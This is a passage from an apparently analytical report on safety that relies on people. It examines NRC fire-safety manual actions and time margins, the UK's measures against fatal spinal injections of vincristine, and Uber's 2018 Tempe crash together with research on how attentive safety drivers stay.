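Plant staff then add time for conditions missing from the drill: four minutes for breathing apparatus, three for a detour around the fire and five for a slower crew. The total is 32 minutes, so the valve would open two minutes too late. The action is still feasible, because a good crew in good conditions would open the valve in time, but the plant has not shown that it is reliable.

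Before it withdrew the rule, the NRC considered setting a standard time margin. It found no directly usable data on how much longer people take in a real fire than in a drill, so it consulted panels of experts in April and May 2004. The results suggested that a factor of two would reasonably cover the uncertainties, which means that operators should have twice as long as they took in the drill. In the example, they would need 40 minutes but have only 30.

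The NRC did not adopt the factor of two as a requirement. It describes the panels' work in an appendix to NUREG-1852 to illustrate how to think about the problem, and says that plants need not always show this margin. A plant can therefore argue for a smaller margin, but two reviewers could also reach different conclusions about the same valve.

A rough calculation with invented inputs shows why a factor of two is sensible. It assumes that crews typically take 20 minutes and that about two-thirds of them take between 15 and 27 minutes. It uses a lognormal distribution, which allows for a few very slow crews. The second row assumes that a real fire slows everyone by a quarter.

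| Chance that a crew is too slow | 30 minutes available | 40 minutes available |
|---|---|---|
| A real fire is like the drill | 9% | 1% |
| A real fire slows every crew by a quarter | 27% | 6% |

With 30 minutes available, the plant could easily pass its drill and still have a failure rate of 1 in 11, or worse than 1 in 4 if the fire slows everyone down. With 40 minutes, the failure rate is 1% if the fire doesn't slow them down. The expert panel had discussed a 1% failure probability as an example of what the margin should achieve, but considered a specific numerical target impractical.

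The plant in the example cannot slow the fire, but it may be able to shorten the job. If storing the tools beside the valve cuts the drill time to 14 minutes, adding the 12 minutes of allowances gives 26 minutes, and doubling the drill time gives 28. The action then passes by either method, without additional training.

Timing the action in a drill matters as much as choosing the margin. The panel heard of a complex action that people estimated would take 30 minutes but that took nearly 90 in a fairly realistic demonstration. Doubling the estimate would still have left the operators nearly 30 minutes short.

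### How long the interim measures lasted

In 2008 GAO reported on visits to 10 of the country's 65 nuclear sites. Some reactors had used interim measures for years. At one, staff had kept up fire watches for more than five years instead of replacing faulty seals around openings in fire barriers. GAO did not choose the sites as a representative sample, so we cannot tell from its examples how common it was to use interim measures for this long.

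The NRC could not say how common they were either, because it had no central database of interim measures or manual actions. Its inspectors based at each plant told GAO they always knew which measures were in place there, but headquarters rarely reviewed the information.

The NRC had also set no maximum duration for fire watches. Its rules required plants to correct problems promptly, and under guidance from 1997 the agency would consider enforcement if a plant missed the first available opportunity for a repair without justifying a longer schedule. A plant with a plausible explanation could therefore keep its fire watch going.

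GAO recommended that the NRC define how long plants could use interim measures, identify those that had exceeded the limit, assess how much they mattered to safety, and set deadlines for ending them. The NRC called the report accurate and complete and said it would give the findings "serious consideration", but did not comment on the recommendations.

The fire record gives some support to the NRC's patience. Plants reported 125 fires between 1995 and 2007, and according to the agency none threatened a reactor's ability to shut down safely. But most were in areas that did not matter for shutdown or started when the reactor was already shut down for refuelling, so they provide little evidence of whether an operator could have reached the right valve in time.

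To resolve their unapproved manual actions by March 2009, plants could modify the equipment, get an exemption or licence change, or adopt a newer approach based on risk analysis. Staff at most of the plants GAO visited preferred one of the last two because modifications would take a lot of resources. By May 2008, the owners of 46 of the 104 operating reactors had said they would adopt the risk-based approach, which lets a plant calculate where a fire would be most dangerous and concentrate its protection there.

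For many plants, then, the interim period could end without a new fire barrier. The NRC might approve the manual action permanently, or an analysis might show that the plant did not need the action. This can be reasonable when a room contains little that can burn and operators have hours to respond, because rebuilding a wall may add almost nothing to safety. But experts told GAO that human error in a fire is difficult to model and that there had been few serious fires to learn from, so a plant that stops relying on a doubtful assumption about its operators could end up relying on a doubtful risk estimate instead.

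The change created another waiting period. The NRC gave each plant that chose the risk-based approach three years of relief from some enforcement, but most plants that answered an industry survey expected to need longer. NRC officials said interim measures could stay in place at some reactors until the change was complete.

GAO returned to the subject in 2012 with *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, which credited the NRC and the plants with progress on fire safety, including new guidance on fires that cause several equipment malfunctions at once. The NRC had not implemented the recommendations on long-running interim measures or the effectiveness of fire wraps, although it had taken some other actions on both.

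### When workarounds add up

Manual actions that look manageable one at a time may together be too much for operators. The NRC recognised this problem long before NUREG-1852. Under an issue it called HF4.3, it planned a standard for judging proposals to fix a safety problem with extra procedures and training instead of new hardware. A plant would have had to check that its procedures and training covered the new tasks and that the extra work did not overload its operators.

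According to the NRC's *Task HF4*, the standard would have applied to new proposals, not to existing emergency procedures. It might also have ruled out some of the cheaper solutions to other safety issues. The NRC did not finish HF4.3 as a separate project and moved the subject into Issue B-17.

The same programme gave the NRC reason to be careful about promises of better procedures. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, it told plants to improve their emergency procedures, and in 1984 it began auditing the results. In 1986 it warned the industry that many plants did not seem to be developing or introducing the new procedures properly.

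The power industry calls a task that makes up for faulty equipment an operator workaround. *Operator Workaround Guideline* (2018), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), covers all kinds of power plants and includes the example of an operator who has to drain water from an oil tank by hand every shift. The job is easy, but it takes time and attention that the operator may need in an emergency. EPRI warns that people come to see a workaround as normal if it stays in place long enough. It recommends that every plant make someone responsible for tracking workarounds and assess their combined burden on operators.

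Manual actions can place a severe burden on operators during a fire. Officials at one nuclear site told GAO that they relied on more than 20 manual actions that operators had to complete within 25 minutes. If a single fire required 20 of them and four operators shared the work equally, each operator would have five minutes per action, including walking time. Even if operators performed each action correctly 99% of the time, and their errors were independent, they would make at least one mistake in about 18% of such fires.

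Under NUREG-1852, a plant has to put all the actions for a given fire on one timeline, allow for those that must wait for another to finish, and show that it has enough people to do them all. But the same operators may also be draining tanks and watching faulty gauges for reasons unrelated to fire, and a fire analysis could easily leave those jobs out.

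## Preventing fatal spinal injections in British hospitals

In November 2001, England's Department of Health told hospitals to train, certify and register everyone who handled cancer drugs for injection into the spine. Since 1985, at least 13 patients in the United Kingdom had died or become paralysed after a doctor injected vincristine, a drug meant for a vein, into the spine. Until August 2014, hospitals did not have to use connectors that prevent this mistake. In February 2014, NHS England (2014), which leads the National Health Service in England, wrote that nobody had reported a case in England since 2001.

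The years without a spinal injection case are much better evidence that the safeguard worked than the apparently clean record of the 737 MAX anti-ice limit. The injections had injured patients often enough to provide a baseline, but no engine inlet was known to have failed from overheating even before pilots got the warning.

### Why the wrong syringe fits

Doctors treat blood cancers with vincristine, which stops cells from dividing. Some of these patients also need other drugs, such as methotrexate, injected into the fluid around the spinal cord (the intrathecal route). Vincristine injected this way is almost always fatal. Noble and Donaldson report in *The quest to eliminate intrathecal vincristine errors* that in the first known case, in 1968, a young leukaemia patient died three days after the injection.

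Hospitals have long used the same fitting, the Luer connector, for intravenous and spinal injections. NHS England's *Transition to NRFit™ connectors for intrathecal and epidural procedures* (2024) explains that a syringe of vincristine therefore attaches to a spinal needle as easily as the correct syringe does.

The doctor usually has plenty of time to read the label before injecting, but no alarm sounds if the drug is wrong. Once the wrong drug has been injected, doctors can do very little. A 10-year-old British girl survived in 1997, probably because of aggressive neurosurgery, but lost the use of her legs.

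### Wayne Jowett and the Toft inquiry

On 4 January 2001, a junior doctor at the Queen's Medical Centre in Nottingham injected vincristine into the spine of Wayne Jowett, an 18-year-old being treated for leukaemia. Jowett died on 2 February. The doctor had worked on the ward for five weeks and had given spinal drugs only once before. His supervisor had been a specialist registrar, a more senior trainee, for three days. Hospital policy was to keep vincristine and the intended spinal drug apart, but both arrived on the ward at the same time.

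The government commissioned an inquiry from Brian Toft, an accident investigator, who found more than 40 weaknesses in the hospital's system. Toft (2001), in *External Inquiry into the adverse incident that occurred at Queen's Medical Centre*, attributed the death to a failure of the whole system, including its people and equipment. His recommendations, as summarised by Patient Safety Learning, included formal chemotherapy training for junior doctors and agreed limits on what staff could do while supervised or shadowing a colleague. He also wanted separate prescription charts, stronger checks that involved the patient and family, and a new spinal needle that intravenous syringes would not fit.

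Supervision adds little protection when each person relies on the other to know the procedure. A junior doctor tends to assume that a supervisor would stop a fatal mistake, and a supervisor new to the job may assume that any drug beside the patient is meant to be there.

A boy's earlier death in Britain followed a similar pattern. The cancer ward was full, so he went to a general ward, where a nurse who did not know the hospital's rule took both drugs into the operating theatre. The doctor who injected them had no experience of giving cancer drugs into the spine and had telephoned a colleague, who told him to go ahead. Training might have taught the nurse the rule, but a list of authorised staff would have kept the doctor from giving the injection.

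*Not again* (2001), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, noted that less than a year before Jowett's death, England's Chief Medical Officer had set a target of zero cases of this error. Hospitals did not yet have a detailed national procedure for meeting it.

### Training and the restrictions around it

The Department of Health revised its guidance in 2003 and 2008. The Scottish Government's *Safe Administration of Intrathecal Cytotoxic Chemotherapy* (2009) closely follows the English version and sets out these requirements:

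- **Training.** Staff have a formal induction, prove their competence, and show every two years that they are up to date.
- **Register.** Only people on a list of trained and authorised staff may prescribe, prepare, check, transport or inject the drugs. If none are available, the hospital cancels the procedure.
- **Time.** The pharmacy normally releases the spinal drug only after it has written proof that the patient has received that day's other injected chemotherapy.
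- **Place.** Doctors give the injection in an area where nobody stores or gives other cancer drugs.
- **Checks.** A second trained person verifies the drug, dose and patient. Staff also tell the patient which drug they are giving and by which route.

Only the first of these is training. The time rule probably protects patients more, because once the vincristine is in the patient's vein, no syringe of it is left to confuse with the spinal drug. The rule is still an administrative control that a pharmacist can break, but it protects the patient even if the doctor has forgotten all of the training. The register also includes a written condition for stopping, which the FAA's two 737 MAX directives lacked.

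The restrictions have exceptions. If a child is under general anaesthesia, or the child's treatment plan requires it, doctors may give the spinal drug first. A hospital may also let less senior doctors give the injections if six senior managers and clinicians sign a waiver and review it every year.

In England the training requirement became stricter. Staff must train annually to stay on the register, and their certificates expire after a year, according to The Royal Marsden Manual's *Administration of systemic anticancer therapies*. Hospital records vary in how well they show competence, as two forms from Salisbury NHS Foundation Trust illustrate. On the *Assessment of Competency for Intrathecal Chemotherapy*, an assessor signs that a named person can perform a specific duty, such as checking or injecting the drug. This is reasonable evidence of competence if the assessor actually watches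 the person work. The *Record of Receipt of Documents about Intrathecal Chemotherapy* is weak evidence of competence because it records only that staff have received and read the rules.

### What hospitals reported and what reviewers found

The department gave NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, until the end of December 2001 to confirm on a checklist that they complied. The Chief Medical Officer's *CMO Annual Report 2004* lists the events that followed.

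| Date | Trusts' own reports | External reviewers' findings |
|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | 32 (21%) not fully compliant | – |
| January 2003 | 44 (34%) not fully compliant | – |
| May 2003 | – | 26 (18%) not compliant |
| June 2003 | All compliant | – |
| January 2005 | All compliant with the revised guidance | – |
| May 2005 | – | 9 of 19 visited not satisfactorily compliant |

Getting trusts to comply even on paper took a lot of pressure. The Chief Medical Officer, Liam Donaldson, intervened personally, and a health minister warned that the chairs of non-compliant trusts would be held to account. Officials later sent warning letters and telephoned chief executives.

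Four months after every trust had reported full compliance, reviewers had found that almost half of the trusts they visited fell short. They were checking 50 measures, so a trust could fail without leaving patients in immediate danger, and the first 19 trusts may not have been typical. But the reviewers learned far more from visits than the department had from three years of checklists. If the department had relied only on the January 2005 returns, its assurance about many hospitals would have been nominal.

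BBC News' *Hospital patient safety warning* (2005) reported that Donaldson wanted hospitals to publish whether they followed safety alerts and inspectors to take non-compliance into account. Five years later, AvMA (2010), a charity for patients harmed by medical care, complained that the NHS still had no robust way to check trusts' declarations about safety alerts in general.

### Infusion bags and new connectors

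The simplest physical change was to stop putting vincristine in a small syringe. Pharmacists first diluted it to at least 10 millilitres in a larger syringe. Hospitals outside the UK still reported errors, so in August 2008 the National Patient Safety Agency (NPSA) recommended 50-millilitre infusion minibags, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Fatalities prompt new guidance on chemotherapy drug*. A doctor would find it virtually impossible to deliver a bag of fluid through a spinal needle.

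The NPSA knew of no error with a minibag, but this is much weaker evidence for the bags than the physical argument. Only about a quarter of respondents to a 2005 survey by an American safety institute used minibags, and the agency was responding to four fatal or serious incidents. If a quarter of doses everywhere came in bags, and the bags gave no protection, there would still be a 32% chance that all four errors involved syringes.

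Noble and Donaldson considered minibags an attractive interim measure but not a full design solution. The Scottish guidance also advised against them in children's units, so children depended more heavily on staff following procedures.

The permanent fix was a connector that would not fit the other route, and it took much longer.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2001 | Toft recommends a spinal needle with a different connection |
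| November 2009 | The NPSA sets deadlines of April 2011 for single spinal injections and April 2013 for epidurals and infusions |
| March 2011 | The NPSA moves the first deadline to April 2012 |
| February 2014 | NHS England requires non-Luer devices for spinal chemotherapy by 20 August 2014 |
| 2016 | ISO publishes ISO 80369-6, the standard for spinal, epidural and nerve-block connectors |
| August 2017 | NHS England begins to introduce NRFit, the connector made to that standard |
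| January 2024 | NHS England tells all providers to finish switching by 31 January 2025 |

Some of the delay came from testing. *An engineered solution to the maladministration of spinal injections* (2009) describes how the Health Department ran bench tests, analysed possible hazards and tried out prototypes in simulated settings. Manufacturers were reluctant to invest because they saw little demand. According to Clinical Services Journal's *Replacements for Luer connectors are being introduced*, they responded to the 2009 alert with about 12 rival, clinically untested connectors, and anaesthetists asked for a single design. The NPSA then had to warn hospitals about a new hazard, spinal devices that would not connect to each other.

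The hospitals could not solve these problems alone. The 2009 and 2011 alerts required them to switch only when suitable devices became available, so the deadlines depended on suppliers the NPSA did not control. But faster change may have been possible. Noble and Donaldson cite a report that Japan made a significant change to its syringe connectors within a year of a patient's death.

By 2014 a complete range of non-Luer devices existed for spinal chemotherapy, so NHS England no longer let trusts comply by recording their continued use of Luer devices in a risk register, an internal list of known hazards. It still accepted this for anaesthesia, where some non-Luer products were not yet available.

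Compliance was still uneven. A central list that NHS England (2022) extracted in May 2022 includes Birmingham Women's and Children's NHS Foundation Trust under the 2014 alert, apparently because the trust had not recorded the work as complete nearly eight years after the deadline.

### Whether the measures worked

The UK had 13 cases between 1985 and 2001, or about 0.76 a year, though the count is approximate because newspapers in 2001 reported "up to 13" over 15 years. At that rate, the UK would have had about five more cases between January 2002 and August 2008, after the national guidance took effect but before the NPSA recommended minibags. Noble and Donaldson describe Jowett as the last British patient to die this way.

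If nothing had changed, the chance of no cases in that period would be about 0.6%. Allowing for the uncertainty in a rate based on only 13 cases raises this to between 1% and 2%. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but we cannot tell from the record how well the measures worked.

| Share of errors prevented | Expected cases, January 2002 to August 2008 | Chance of no cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 0.6% |
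| Half | 2.5 | 8% |
| 80% | 1.0 | 36% |
| 95% | 0.25 | 78% |

A programme that prevented four in five errors could easily have recorded no cases, just like one that prevented nearly all of them. Even a programme that worked perfectly in half the hospitals and not at all in the rest would have had an 8% chance of recording no cases. Reviewers found roughly that split in compliance in 2005.

It is also impossible to tell from these figures how much the training contributed. Hospitals introduced it together with the register, the separation rules and the extra checks, and pharmacists were using larger syringes for at least part of the period. The wide publicity about Jowett's death and the manslaughter charge against the supervising doctor probably also made other doctors more careful for a while. If trusts had introduced the measures at different times, researchers could have compared their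 results. With fewer than one case a year nationally, though, they would have needed to count near misses instead of deaths.

Franklin, Panesar and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying systems failures in the pathway to a catastrophic event*, looked for near misses. They searched nine million incident reports from England and Wales, filed between November 2003 and May 2013, for problems with vincristine and related drugs in patients who were also receiving spinal drugs. They found 38 reports of such problems, none of which caused harm. Staff most often breached the defences of separation in time (16 reports) and separation in place (eight). Six reports involved problems that the national procedure did not cover, some of which were major hazards.

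These reports give some support to using several safeguards together. Staff broke the separation rules and no patient was hurt, perhaps because someone noticed or a later check worked. However, we cannot calculate a failure rate from the reports, because nobody knows how many breaches went unreported, including those that staff did not notice.

Hospitals could have directly measured one safeguard, the rule that a pharmacist releases a spinal drug only after seeing proof that the patient has received the intravenous one. In a seeded test, an auditor would request the spinal drug without that proof and count how often the pharmacist released it. The test would use a dummy syringe and no patient, so a hospital could run it safely many times a year.

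### Comparison with warnings alone

After a death in 1990, Britain's medicines regulator introduced a colour-coding scheme, but more cases followed, including Jowett's. The Scottish Government later advised that colour coding of syringes and containers was unreliable.

In the United States, the FDA recommended better labels in 1991. In 1994 the World Health Organization (WHO) reported that the labels had eliminated these injection errors there. The next American case came in 1995. A safety institute issued alerts in 1998 and 2000, and two more patients died in 2003 and 2005. The WHO had taken a few years without a known case as proof that the labels worked, but the error was rare enough that such a gap could occur by chance.

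The numbers are too small to support a contrast between these deaths and Britain's record of none. Noble and Donaldson mention at least five American cases between 1995 and 2005. The United States has roughly five times Britain's population, so the same rate in Britain would produce about one case in 11 years, with a 37% chance of none. Many American cases probably never reached the medical journals, which would make the true contrast larger, but the fall in Britain's own rate is still better evidence.

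Written procedures were not always enough either. Noble and Donaldson report further cases in Spain and Germany despite extensive published guidance. Britain also sent reviewers into hospitals and pressured their managers, which may explain part of its success. Donaldson led much of that effort as Chief Medical Officer and was one of Franklin's co-authors, but his account is quite critical of how slowly hospitals complied.

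### Connector adoption and the errors that remain

Errors with vincristine have continued abroad. *Inadvertent intrathecal vincristine administration causes fatalities* reports 120 known cases worldwide, 44 of them in the United States and Canada, and states that the true number is unknown. This total includes legal claims, media reports and personal communications, so it is not directly comparable with the 58 cases that Noble and Donaldson counted.

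Other countries are adopting the connectors too. Gillette Children's Hospital began the first American conversion to NRFit, according to the manufacturer B. Braun. Ireland's national health service issued its own alert, *Implementation of NRFit™*, in November 2025.

In England, a trust can declare compliance with the 2024 alert and still use some Luer devices. On the day of the deadline, NHS England updated its *National Patient Safety Alert* to let trusts declare compliance if they had made every effort to find NRFit products and none existed for a procedure, or if a national professional body considered the NRFit version unsuitable. Trusts must assess the risk, get each exception approved by a committee that reports to the board, and review it annually. This is a sensible way to handle missing products, but the number of compliant trusts will overstate how many have removed the hazard completely.

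A connector also cannot detect what is inside a syringe. Anaesthetists have injected tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, into the spine after mistaking it for local anaesthetic. *Refractory Status Epilepticus Following Erroneous Intrathecal Injection of Tranexamic Acid* recommends NRFit but warns that it may not prevent such a mix-up, because a doctor can draw the wrong drug into the correct syringe. Separate storage and independent checks are still needed to prevent that error.

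The 2008 guidance remains in force alongside the connectors and sets the minimum requirements for NHS spinal chemotherapy. The NHS's Specialist Pharmacy Service says in *Managing an intrathecal chemotherapy service* that an update is under way. Hospitals introduced the training and separation rules while they waited for a physical barrier, and have kept them because the barrier blocks only one way of making the mistake.

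## Safety drivers in automated cars

Companies that test automated cars on public roads put a trained employee, known as a safety driver, in the car to take over when the software makes a mistake. After hours in which nothing went wrong, the driver may have two seconds to notice the mistake and brake, whereas a doctor about to inject a cancer drug has time to read the label. According to *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023), a study of safety drivers, companies recruit experienced drivers to supervise imperfect vehicles in high-risk traffic.

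A nuclear plant could have shut down while its owner installed a bigger strainer. A car company has a better reason to keep its test cars on the road, because it uses the drives to find and correct errors in the software. Banning the tests would remove the danger they pose but also delay those corrections.

Companies select and train the safety drivers they employ, and can watch them at work. Ordinary owners of cars with driver-assistance features must also supervise the automation, but nobody screens them or checks how they supervise it. Evidence about one group therefore applies only loosely to the other.

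### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own experimental driving system, had one operator behind the wheel. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

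| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | – | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
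| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and starts a one-second pause | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still in the pause | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | – |
| 0.02 | – | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | Car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | – |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software detected Herzberg early enough but never predicted her path correctly. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not calculate that she was walking steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would continue along their lanes. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

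Uber designed the one-second pause to prevent false alarms. If avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If the car could still avoid the collision after the pause, it braked as hard as Uber allowed, which was about three-quarters of what police later found it could do. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to lessen an unavoidable impact.

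The car gave no alert when the pause began, and an operator who waited for one had 0.2 seconds to prevent the crash, so she had to see the pedestrian herself. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start braking, and concluded that this was probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The operator's task was feasible by the standard the NRC applies to manual actions in a fire, but Uber still needed evidence that its operators would do it reliably.

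### What Uber had removed

Uber had weakened or removed four other safeguards and relied on the operator to make up for them.

| Safeguard | Why Uber changed it | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking | Its radar could interfere with Uber's, and the brakes could not prioritise commands from two systems | Uber's software and the operator |
| Immediate hard braking by Uber's software | False alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason | The operator, during a one-second pause |
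| Hard braking to soften an unavoidable crash | The NTSB gives no separate reason | An alert and a gradual slowdown |
| A second employee in the car | A new tablet made it easier to record events, and Uber could run more cars | One operator doing both jobs |

The first three are engineering controls. Volvo's system switched off automatically whenever Uber's was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, using 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

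Volvo stood to benefit from that result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car's speed was also close to the 43 mph limit for the system's pedestrian protection. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, got a similar result in tests with a real car and a crash dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

Uber had a sound technical reason to switch off Volvo's system, but its engineers solved the problem within nine months of the crash. They changed the frequency of Uber's radar and worked with Volvo on which braking command should take priority. If they could have done this earlier, Uber was relying on the operator in place of an engineering control it could have had.

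The second employee had sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber merged the two jobs in September and October 2017, about five months before the crash. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. A second person might have noticed the pedestrian and would have made it much harder for the driver to watch television, although adding a person is not an engineering control.

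### A trained operator whom nobody was watching

The operator of the Uber car that crashed in Tempe had trained for at least three weeks. Uber's trainees practised on a closed track, where motorised dummies imitated jaywalkers, and had to pass written and driving tests. They then spent a week on the road with a mentor. After her training, the operator drove the Tempe route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber gave her a performance award. The NTSB ruled out her driving experience and her knowledge of the system as factors in the crash.

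The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes before the crash, and she spent 34% of that time looking down towards the phone. On her previous pass along the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel a third of a mile.

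If a hazard had appeared at a random moment in the drive, there was about a one-in-three chance that the operator would have been looking down. This figure covers only one operator on one evening, but Uber had cameras facing its operators and could have calculated the same figure for all of them.

The NTSB called the Uber safety driver's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated system less carefully when it rarely fails. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. By watching a show, the driver also deliberately broke the company's phone ban, which in HSE's terms is a violation rather than a slip. More training in emergency manoeuvres would not have fixed either problem.

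Supervision might have stopped operators from using their phones. Uber said that managers checked videos of operators at random, but it could not document how often, and it acknowledged that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of misconduct. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. It retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine.

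Uber kept records only when a check found an infraction, so it could not work out how common phone use was. The same records could mean that half the operators checked were breaking the rule, if managers had checked 36, or 2%, if they had checked 900. Uber did know before the crash that some trained operators used their phones at the wheel. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos, although a few minutes of that evening's recording would probably have revealed the problem.

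Drug testing was another safeguard that Uber only partly carried out. Its policy called for tests before employment, at random and after a crash, but this operator had never taken one, even after Herzberg's death. The NTSB found no sign that the operator was impaired.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

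Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. It put two employees in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and removed the software's one-second pause before emergency braking. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

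Arizona had not required Uber to apply for permission or explain how it would keep operators attentive. The NTSB recommended that the state require both and have experts review each application. It also recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, require companies to submit safety assessments. By late 2019, only 16 companies had done so voluntarily, while 62 had permits to test in California.

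### How attention changes during long drives

Experiments support the NTSB's view that people are poor at monitoring automation, although most of the participants were ordinary drivers.

Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the road*, put 28 people through two one-hour drives in a simulator, one in which they drove and one in which they only supervised the car. The researchers measured brain activity and how much of the time the participants' eyes were closed. Signs of fatigue increased during both drives and were higher overall when people were supervising. These measures are evidence that people became tired, but they don't show how many hazards people missed. The participants were mostly young, with an average age of 27, and came from a university's online forum.

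Scanlon and colleagues describe an earlier simulator experiment by Greenlee and colleagues that measured hazard detection directly. Over 40 minutes, detection declined both in people who were driving and in people who were supervising the automation. Only the supervisors became worse at telling hazards from harmless events, and they raised more false alarms.

The problem also appears on real roads. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues had people drive four cars, including a Tesla Model 3, while responding to signals in a detection task. Their performance fell more over time when the car was partly automated. It also varied between cars, with the slowest responses in a Volvo, so the system's design may matter as well as the driver.

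A driver's awareness can suffer in well under an hour. Researchers at Macquarie University in Australia asked people to cover about six kilometres in a simulator. Downes (2025) reports in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* that those using automation travelled further before reacting to hazards than those who were driving, yet rated their own awareness higher. A company therefore learns little by asking its safety drivers whether they are paying attention.

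The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that the decline in attention comes from the artificial watching tasks that experimenters impose. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* treats this criticism as serious but cites similar declines in realistic driving studies and in military surveillance. Hancock's criticism also applies less to safety drivers, because their employer imposes a long watching task as part of the job.

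People do better when the car warns them in time, but the Tempe operator needed to act without any useful warning. In realistic tests of a planned automated system, drivers who got a request to take over before the hazard appeared generally performed about as well as in ordinary driving. Several were still looking away from the road just after the request, and Pipkorn and colleagues found that it can take at least 15 seconds for drivers to watch the road as much as they normally do.

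Better software can make safety drivers less reliable, because people tend to watch a system less closely when it rarely fails (automation complacency). Suppose a company reduces dangerous software errors from 100 a year to 10, and its safety drivers then miss 5% of them instead of 1%. The software makes 90% fewer dangerous errors, but the expected number that drivers miss falls only by half, from 1 a year to 0.5.

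### Whether training and cameras help

The content of training makes some difference. In a 2024 study, DeGuzman and Donmez found that drivers took over faster after training that emphasised their responsibility for the car than after training on the system's limitations. Other researchers have found that people respond faster after several rides. Neither result shows that training and practice, both of which the Tempe operator had, will keep someone attentive in the third hour of a shift, months after the course.

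An unannounced test could show whether operators stay attentive. Uber already had a closed track and motorised dummies, so it could have set the software to ignore a dummy at the end of an ordinary shift and counted how many operators braked in time. The car would need an independent emergency brake, and the operators would have to agree in advance to occasional tests.

After the crash, Uber installed a driver-monitoring camera that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. The NTSB concluded that this camera and the second operator together begin "to address the oversight deficiencies".

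A chime from the camera in the final seconds might not have prevented the Tempe crash. The operator's last look down began about six seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver had to be braking fully about two seconds before impact to stop in time. A chime three seconds into that look would have left her about one second to look up, see Herzberg and brake, and a chime after five seconds would have come too late.

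The camera could have warned her many times earlier, though. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. She might have put the phone away after repeated chimes, particularly if she knew a supervisor would see the reports. A camera like this is therefore most useful if someone acts on the reports, which makes it partly an administrative control.

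A safety driver can also look at the road without taking much in. Scanlon and colleagues found that brain activity changed before behaviour did, and suggest that brain sensors could detect fading attention sooner. They tested the sensors in a simulator, and nobody has yet shown that an alert based on them would make a tired safety driver reliable.

### The record of supervised testing

Companies can point to crash records that make supervised testing look fairly safe. Uber's cars were in 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the crash that killed Herzberg. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In two, the test car struck something. It clipped a bent post in one, and in the other the operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. In the remaining two, a pedestrian vandalised a stationary test car.

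This record may have been due to good software, good operators or little exposure to danger. Uber could not tell from it how often operators were looking at their phones, but could have learned this from its own videos.

Waymo's robotaxis, which now run without anyone at the wheel, provide some support for testing as a route to an engineering control. The company claims 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than the average human driver over 127 million driverless miles (Fortune, 2026). In the same article, David Zipper of MIT cautions that we don't yet know whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. Even if Waymo is right, the figure doesn't measure how well its safety drivers performed, because it covers only miles driven without them.

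California collects data that seems more relevant. It requires companies that test automated cars to report disengagements, which are times when a person has to take over from the software, and to include the time, place and a description of each. According to *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025), research has found about one accident for every 178 disengagements.

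The 1-in-178 figure is not the rate at which safety drivers fail. In some disengagements, the driver takes over as a precaution when the car would have driven safely, and some accidents are another driver's fault. If a safety driver misses an error and nothing happens, the error may not appear in the data at all.

The same gap affects a study of safety drivers in Las Vegas. They supervised trainees who drove the cars remotely, so the errors came from people, not software. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) counts 183 interventions in about 14,290 kilometres, or one every 78 kilometres. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) reports that in roughly a fifth of them, the trainee had braked too late for a stop sign or traffic light.

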